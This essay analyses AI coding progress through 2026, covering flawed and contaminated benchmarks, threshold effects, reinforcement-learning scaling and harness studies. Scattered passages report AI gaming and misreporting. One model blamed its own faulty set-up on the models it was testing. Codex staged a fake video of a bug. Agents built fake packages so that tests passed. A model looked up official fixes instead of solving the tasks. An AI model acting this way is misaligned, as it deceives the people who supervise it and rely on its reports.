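The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, just above the record. Such a limit makes real progress look small. Suppose a model fails all 82 flawed tasks and 40 of the 418 sound ones, scoring 75.6%. A successor that fails half as many sound tasks would score only 79.6%.

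Contamination, in contrast, raises scores. It occurs when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, which many companies use as training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

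OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with questions about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Near the top of the scale, a model that has memorized more about these projects may therefore score higher than one that is better at programming.

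OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for these reasons in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Its findings were much worse than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Epoch AI had based that estimate partly on the fact that maintainers had merged the original fixes, but the tests that come with a merged fix can still reject other good fixes.

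The six-point rise is therefore the result of a test that no longer measured progress well, and we can learn little from it about whether models were improving more slowly. Contamination may have inflated the earlier gains too, so the fast rise before August 2025 isn't a reliable measure of progress either.

The flaws also matter for METR's merge study, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on a small, non-random set of failed patches and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 tasks. But if faulty tests are as common among the hard tasks as OpenAI found, the true merge rates could be somewhat higher than METR's figures.

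### The successors to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the leading score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Such a rise would be unlikely if models had almost stopped improving at this kind of work.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated search flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these more closely, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

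Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. The leading score was 80.3%, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as solved. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem that the engineers chose most often was overly lenient tests. Because these tests accept incomplete work, a high score is almost as hard to interpret as a low one.

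Other companies have built replacements. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 problems in five programming languages and uses private code to reduce contamination. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. In ProgramBench, agents build new programs from an idea instead of repairing existing ones.

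Of the successors, FrontierCode comes closest to the question METR asked its maintainers. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created 150 tasks with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch that fails any of the blocking requirements scores zero. A patch that meets them all gets a score that also reflects less essential qualities, such as readability.

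In addition to running the usual tests, the grading checks that a patch doesn't change unrelated files. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. A language model adapts some of the reference tests to each solution so that a correct patch doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name. A model also judges some aspects of the code's quality.

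Ordinary tests can miss flaws in how code is written. In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output was the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would end up there.

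In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so these averages imply scores of roughly 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The headline figure of 13.4% is low partly because Cognition selected the hardest tasks.

Scores have since risen. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in October, about 20 points above Opus 4.8's score four months earlier. Because a patch that fails a blocker scores zero, at least 54.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every blocker. The benchmark changed from its first version to version 1.1 between the two scores, so some of the gain may not be real. Still, this is the best available evidence on how often models newer than those in METR's study write mergeable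 code, and it suggests that the rate is low but rising fast.

Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents. It keeps the tasks private, which limits contamination but makes them harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research group, rated the benchmark "Not enough info" in its review, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

FrontierCode and SWE-bench both judge a single change to code that people wrote. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark published in March 2026, tests what happens when agents keep extending their own code. An agent writes a program, then has to build on it over several rounds of new requirements. In most runs, the code became more repetitive and more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions. This supports O'Bryant's complaint about maintainable structure and shows that agents are weak at long-term design. But the decline happens within a project, not from one generation of models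 to the next, so this result alone doesn't show whether newer models are getting better at it.

### Tasks from Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and the results show how a fixed standard can hide improvement. No model met the standard for employees in either round, the first in October 2026 and the second in November. The October round covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

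In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

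The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement, which fits the results Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models instead of a mistake in its own set-up, which would have misled a supervisor who read only the conclusion.

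Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November round. This shows that their performance was low, but it doesn't show that improvement is slowing, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% and still fail every task. The two rounds were also only a month apart, which is too short a time to establish a trend.

The choice of tasks can hide progress too. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own work in an earlier test, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch AI had partly automated chart-making in its daily work. Epoch AI also removed the chart task from the test, so the only task a model could do reliably no longer counted towards the score.

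## Why do some releases feel like large jumps and others like small ones?

Epoch AI began to automate its charts once models could usually get a basic one right on the first try. As models steadily become more reliable, a task becomes worth delegating once their reliability passes a certain level. Because of this threshold effect, one release can feel like a large jump and the next like a small one, even if both improve by the same amount.

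### The jump of November 2025

Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements. But he thinks the models, combined with their harnesses, crossed "an invisible line" between often making mistakes and being reliable enough for daily use.

METR's measurements are consistent with calling Opus 4.5 "incremental". At the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, GPT-5's time horizon of 3.6 hours would have grown to about 6.4 hours by the release of Opus 4.5. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours. The estimates are too uncertain to tell whether Opus 4.5 was above or below the trend, but they show no sign of a large jump.

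Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also dates the change to November and attributes it mostly to Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dates it to December. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and he denied that the change had been gradual.

The holidays may explain the different dates. Fowler says the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models, and Willison recalls tinkering with them in December before using them for real work in January. People date a jump from when they notice it, which can be weeks after the release. They also remember different models. Fowler names GPT-5.2, and so did Willison (2026) in a January post, but Willison's later list of OpenAI's November releases includes only versions of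 GPT-5.1.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent must get all of them right. If it has a 90% chance of success at each step, its chance of completing the task is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Suppose also that the task takes a developer an hour by hand. Writing instructions for an agent and checking its result takes the developer 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the developer throws its work away and does the task by hand. The average time is then 20 minutes plus the agent's failure rate times 60 minutes.

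| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task | Developer's average time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 73 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 58 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 31 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 21 minutes |

At 90% reliability, a task takes the developer longer with the agent than without it, and at 95% it takes about the same time. At 99% the agent halves the time, so the developer starts using it every day and remembers that release as the large jump. The next improvement cuts errors per step tenfold but saves only ten more minutes, because the developer still has to write instructions and check the work.

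The same pattern appears when models improve at a steady pace. In the next table, each imaginary model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Model | Errors per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.63% | 88% | 29% |
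| 7 | 0.31% | 94% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 97% | 73% |

Someone who tries only 20-step tasks sees rapid improvement up to model 5 and then a plateau. Someone who tries 200-step tasks finds the first four models useless and sees the biggest gains from models 6, 7 and 8, when the first person thinks progress has nearly stopped.

Thresholds are not the whole explanation, because releases also improve on earlier models by different amounts. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) found that the top score on the intelligence index published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis jumped three to five points about once a quarter, with smaller steps in between. The rise looks smoother over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that the leading ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

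### When agents catch their own mistakes

Multiplying the steps together assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Real agents break both assumptions.

Errors tend to cluster on particular tasks. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes asking several generations of models to build a program that plays a board game well. Without guidance, the models all failed in the same ways and suggested many of the same bad ideas. A model that misunderstands a task like this will fail almost every time, however reliable it is at the individual steps.

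An agent can also notice and fix its mistakes. If it gets 90% of steps right at first and repairs 80% of its errors, 98% of the steps end up right, which raises its chance of completing the 20-step task from 12% to 67%. A model that is no better at writing code but much better at checking it can therefore seem like a large jump.

When Luu asked agents when a bug had entered a program, their answers were completely wrong about half the time. Asking them to test their answers by running code removed most of the wrong ones, and worked better than having several agents review each other's analysis.

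The check has to be real, though. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to prove it had found the change that caused a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it, but it had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. Luu found this out only when he tried to reproduce the bug himself.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Researchers were already arguing about such sudden jumps in 2023.

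Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule could create such jumps. Many of the tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each digit right, it will get a five-digit answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. When the researchers used a measure that gave partial credit for close answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements.

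Wei objected that a correct answer is what people want from arithmetic. Both sides have a point, for coding agents as well as arithmetic. An all-or-nothing score is a poor guide to whether a model's underlying ability has jumped, but it can be a good guide to how useful the model is. For example, a payment system that charges customers but never records their orders is less than half as useful as one that does both.

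### Fable 5 and the second turning point

Willison dates his second turning point to June and July 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, became unavailable after three days because of US export controls, and returned on 1 July. Two of his projects show what he means by solving problems through brute force.

When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display glitch in Safari, the model built its own screenshot tool and set up a logging server to find the cause. In November, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and Fable 5.2 located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres. This kind of brute force depends on the agent recognising which attempts have failed.

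Luu's board-game project gives some independent support for this. Fable began with the same bad ideas as earlier models, but after 15 to 20 corrections it could work effectively in an automated loop, which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do. All three would have failed a test that allowed no corrections, but someone who corrected them would have noticed a large difference.

Willison's third turning point, in 3D modelling and game development, followed in the autumn. If Fable 5.2 proves to be a fourth, he thinks the reason will be that the model can build any software a person can imagine and describe clearly. He published eight releases of his own projects in the three weeks before he wrote this. A new ability could explain that burst of work, but so could a modest gain that made a backlog of old problems worth attempting.

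### Why better models might matter less

O'Bryant describes a similar threshold, when agents could run reliably in automated feedback loops, but expects better models to matter much less from now on. In his example, a developer tells an agent to make a button, click it and check that it works. The agent makes useful progress on each attempt and can reliably judge whether a person would agree that it works.

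The arithmetic supports him on tasks like these. If the loop repairs 95% of errors, raising first-try reliability from 90% to 95% per step raises success on the 20-step task from 90% to 95%. Without the loop, the same improvement would raise it from 12% to 36%.

The work O'Bryant finds models bad at is harder to check in a loop. He treats the model's code as a rough draft, revises it heavily, and still underestimates how long the revision will take. He tells agents never to write documentation. A model working in a loop can click a button to see whether it works, but it has no comparable test of whether code is easy to maintain or a manual contains the right information. So he doubts that progress on work that can be tested this way will carry over to work that can't.

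O'Bryant leaves open one route to a tenfold gain. Better testing practices and tools might let developers work around the models' weaknesses and safely rely on code that nobody has read, even for critical systems.

Reports that developers were tiring of the leading models, such as The Information's in October 2026, seemed to support him. In *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 cites The Information as reporting that the top ten high-performance models' share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. OpenRouter is a service that connects developers to models from many companies.

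EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in model intelligence now goes with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. This is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because the article doesn't name the source of the estimate or the scale it uses.

### Have developers lost interest, or are they saving money?

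Developers may be using the best models more even as those models' share of use falls, because total use is growing quickly. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the service processed 25 times as many tokens in the year to November 2026 as in the year before. If the top models' share fell by three-quarters over the same period, they would still have processed about six times as many tokens as before.

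Token counts also give a lot of weight to cheap, repetitive work. Agents reread their earlier work at every step, and by November they accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 73% of tokens in one week that month, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. The *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows a similar split in June on Vercel's service, where Anthropic received 61% of spending for 32% of tokens.

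Vercel's data also helps reconcile developer fatigue with the six-week half-life that Cawley reported. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 was among the most heavily used models on Vercel two weeks after its release. Teams can switch models quickly to get a cheaper one, so rapid switching is weak evidence of demand for the most capable models.

Fable 5 is a better test because it was both the most capable and the most expensive model on the market. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the payments company Ramp uses billing data from its business customers. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens these customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost half as much, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled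 at 11% two months after release.

Ramp attributes the limited use of Fable 5 to its price. Willison (2026) draws the same conclusion from Ramp's July spending data, in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 took 28% of spending on Anthropic models and Fable 5 took 8%. Developers don't always choose the model themselves. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, some businesses say they set a cheaper model as the default for the whole company.

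More recent figures show no general move away from the best models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up slightly from 67.7%. Spending by engineering teams had fallen from its summer peak, but their usage was rising and prices were dropping.

This evidence still partly supports O'Bryant. If customers won't pay twice as much for the best model, the difference must be worth less to them than the extra cost. Tunguz calculates that the six models that handled 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one August week offered about 77% of the leading model's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. That is good enough for many jobs. He says the best model is most clearly worth its price for software architecture and security design, but he gives no data for this.

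### How the choice of task changes the verdict

After GPT-5.5 came out, Luu saw users disagree about whether it was better or worse than GPT-5.4, and whether it was cheaper or more expensive. He found support for each of these views in three small benchmarks. GPT-5.4 did better and cost much less on one code-optimization task, while GPT-5.5 was substantially better at writing a program to play a game.

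Chance also affects how large a release feels, because a developer's first afternoon with a new model is weak evidence of how good it is. On the first optimization task, the best and worst GPT set-ups differed by 0.069 in average speed-up, and repeated runs of GPT-5.5 on that task had a standard deviation of 0.075. If the other set-ups vary as much, someone who tries the best and the worst once each will get a better result from the worst about a quarter of the time.

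Harder tasks can still reveal differences between models that seem equally good in everyday use. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built a benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to finance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched on 1 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November. This shows that models can keep improving in ways most users would never notice. It isn't evidence of a jump in coding, because software engineering is only one of the fields and Kan and colleagues consider GPT-6.2 Astra bad at it.

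### Harder tasks and larger numbers of agents

O'Bryant's argument is strongest if developers keep giving agents the same sort of work, but many change what they attempt. Willison resolved to take on as many new projects as he liked in 2026, and has used Fable 5.2 on problems he had put off for years. Such a change is like moving from the 20-step column to the 200-step column in the second table above.

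Luu describes similar changes in his own work. He wanted to know how many users run into a fault for every one who reports it, and a typical answer was 200. He thinks this analysis would once have taken him a couple of days, but with agents it took about 15 minutes of his time. He says he would not previously have thought such analyses worth the time, so the hours saved are a poor measure of what he gained.

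The reliability a developer needs also depends on how many agents are running and who checks their work. In Luu's experience, an agent breaks a clear written instruction about once in every 100 days of running. A developer who supervises ten agents would face one lapse every ten days, which a review will usually catch. A company with a thousand agents would face ten a day. If a new model made a tenth as many lapses, the company would notice on the first day, but the developer might not notice for months.

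## What caused the recent gains, and could those causes run out?

Models became reliable enough to cross these thresholds because companies pretrained larger models, trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, let them compute for longer while answering, and put them in better harnesses. Most of the gain since late 2024 seems to come from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made useful. Companies can probably no longer expand reinforcement learning cheaply, but progress on the main measurements had not visibly slowed by November 2026.

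### From larger models to longer training

Until GPT-4, much of the progress came from larger pretraining runs. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the amount of computation it used for pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, but OpenAI quietly retired it, and the industry turned to reinforcement learning.

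Willison's review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), quotes Karpathy as saying that reinforcement learning gave so much capability per dollar that companies used compute meant for pretraining on it instead. As a result, he said, the models of 2025 were about the same size as their predecessors but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check this, though it fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve faster than other models.

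### One training cycle on a coding task

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an automatic check, such as a test suite, passes. Take the online shop that wrongly charges postage on orders over £50. One cycle of training on this task might go as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt with the shop's code and a description of the fault.
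2. It makes 16 separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the code. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
3. The training software runs the tests on each attempt.
4. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
5. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that successful attempts become more likely.

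The size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that this method, called GRPO, saves developers from training a second network to estimate how well the model should do. If r is an attempt's reward, its score (called its advantage) is:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. The update makes all the tokens in a successful attempt more likely, including those in any pointless detour.

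When all 16 attempts at a problem pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from leaving such problems out of the calculation and retiring problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Very hard tasks also teach the model almost nothing, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts.

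Developers therefore need harder tasks as models improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so training on similar ones would teach it almost nothing.

### Why code suits this training and maintainability doesn't

A computer can reset a software project and run the same tests thousands of times without human help, but it can't check maintainability this way, because poor structure causes problems months later, when someone tries to change the program. Reviewers also disagree about maintainability. In METR's merge study, maintainers rejected human patches that their own projects had already merged. Product sense is even harder to reward, because a developer would have to release a feature and wait to see whether people use it.

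If the reward depends only on tests, clean, convoluted and cheating patches all get the same reward as long as they pass. When Dan and colleagues cut agents off from the internet, some agents that couldn't download a software package built a fake one outside their patch. The tests then passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in a clean copy. A training system that ran tests in the agent's workspace would reward this behaviour.

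Developers can replace the tests with an AI judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift, in fields with no definite right answer, towards using language models to score answers against weighted lists of criteria. It argues that training can still work when the judge makes some errors. If that holds for code quality, O'Bryant's distinction between what models are getting better at and what they still lack may not last. But a judge reading a patch still can't observe how hard the program will be to change next year.

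### More computation while answering

Reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of longer reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the gains came from training and how much from answer-time compute. The philosopher Toby Ord compares an early reasoning model with the model it came from in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Training improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but the larger gain came from letting the model reason for about 30 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that the older models could not have done some of the new tasks, however much answer-time compute they used.

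Many models now have a setting for how much effort to spend, which allows a cleaner test. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting for eight models while keeping the tasks and the harness fixed. More effort often, but not always, raised the total number of tasks solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five that it had previously failed but failed eight that it had previously solved. Each task ran only once, so chance could explain the drop.

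Part of the benefit of higher effort came from looking up answers rather than from better programming. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed that history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

Extra reasoning effort is also expensive. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, more effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. But turning reasoning off can also raise costs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Sun and colleagues started at the lowest setting and raised it only after a failed check, which worked at least as well as using the top setting. Developers can do the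 same only where a reliable check exists.

AI bills can rise without AI becoming poorer value, because the models may be doing larger tasks that would also take a person longer. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 involved larger tasks.

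### What better harnesses add

Several studies have tested the same model in different harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs also included repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many. Switching models changed the result on 26%.

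Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and the number of tasks it solved changed by no more than one. They cite similar results for another harness, where 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain with a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. Dan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three open-weight models. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

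Given these results, harnesses are unlikely to be the main cause of the recent gains on benchmarks. Opus 5's results could hide a benefit from a better harness, because it solved 35 or 36 of the 45 tasks and flawed tests may have made most of the rest impossible. But the weaker models had plenty of room to improve, and no harness was consistently best for them either. However, all the harnesses in these studies could already run code and react to the results, so the studies don't measure how much developers gained when agents replaced copying and pasting.

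A harness matters more when a model reaches its context or output limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's context to about 20,000 tokens and compared two ways of managing it. Shortening old tool results raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks.

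Practitioners have reported that Claude Opus 4.5's scores differ by 4 to 10 points depending on the harness, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks. Some of that difference may be chance, since ten identical runs differed by up to 6 points in a test cited by Liu and Han.

Harnesses have a clearer effect on token use than on success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Lynch's complaint about OpenCode was also about delay, and a harness can waste a developer's time without lowering the quality of the final code.

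### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how a model's pass rate rises with more reinforcement learning. An S-shaped curve fitted well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of the possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Its pass rate is 40% at 10,000 hours, 56% at 100,000 and just under 60% at a million.

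The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. The slowdown within a run is therefore predictable, but the formula assumes that the model and training data stay fixed, and both can change. A larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Longer outputs slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. In one set-up, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

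Pretraining may therefore still matter a lot, because reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better model. Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, although one run that combined mathematics and code followed the same kind of curve. Khatri and colleagues left long tasks with many tool calls, the kind that coding agents do, for future work.

Researchers in 2026 have looked for ways to get more learning from the same compute. *DéjàQ* evolves new, checkable problems of suitable difficulty. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) tries to predict which problems will be useful, because running them to find out takes extra attempts.

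### The case for a slowdown

The compute used for reinforcement learning grew quickly because it started small. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, which came out four months earlier. Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute could grow faster than that only until it made up a large share of the total, and Epoch AI thought it might reach that point in as little as a year.

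Estimates differ on how much reinforcement learning early reasoning models used. Epoch AI put its cost for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 20% of the cost of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for a related model, R1-Zero. By July 2025, according to Ord, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

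The cost of each further tenfold increase rises steeply as this share grows:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

If total training compute grows fourfold a year, a 5.5-fold increase takes about 15 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3.

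Ord also argues that this training scales poorly. Using 100 times more compute to answer a mathematics exam raised scores from about 20% to 80%, and he estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before scaling became expensive. His estimate comes from a few OpenAI charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, so it is a rough guide to coding. It also assumes that nothing else changes, but companies improve their methods and starting models at the same time.

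Reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains that a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it gets feedback only after producing a whole chain of work. An eight-hour task gives one pass-or-fail result, while ten-minute tasks could give 48 in the same time. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) offers a guess that training on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts. A reader who replied to Redwood Research thought 10,000 attempts were more likely.

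The supply of chips is growing more slowly too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Money could become a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued but spending stopped growing, the capacity added each year would be only about 1.5 times the amount added the year before.

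However, slower chip growth doesn't lead directly to slower progress. Chip growth slowed around 2024, when models started to improve faster. Companies can also concentrate their chips on the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

### Would better training environments bring a jump?

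A training environment consists of a task, the software an agent works in and the check that scores the result. In 2025, some people argued that companies had expanded reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that models would improve much faster once good ones were available, even without more compute.

Redwood Research agreed that environments would improve but doubted that this would push progress above the trend. It argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which seems exceptional to the people working on it, and that better environments were already contributing to the trend. Companies that spend more on environments also have to take effort away from other useful work.

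AI companies could afford to spend more on training environments. Redwood Research calculated that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that copies of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI bought hundreds.

Progress could still have jumped if models became able to build good environments themselves. Redwood Research guessed that this would require an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which models might reach in three years. Naam projects that leading models reached that level on clean, well-specified tasks within about a year of that guess. But their horizons on real work are far shorter, so they may still be unable to build good environments.

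The time horizon has grown faster than Redwood Research expected. It projected that models would succeed half the time at month-long tasks by about September 2028, which implies a doubling every six or seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every three and a half months, though with a very wide margin of error. But horizons had already been doubling about every four months since 2023, so Redwood Research underestimated the existing trend, and there is still no clear sign that better environments caused a separate jump.

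### Has growth returned to a slower pace?

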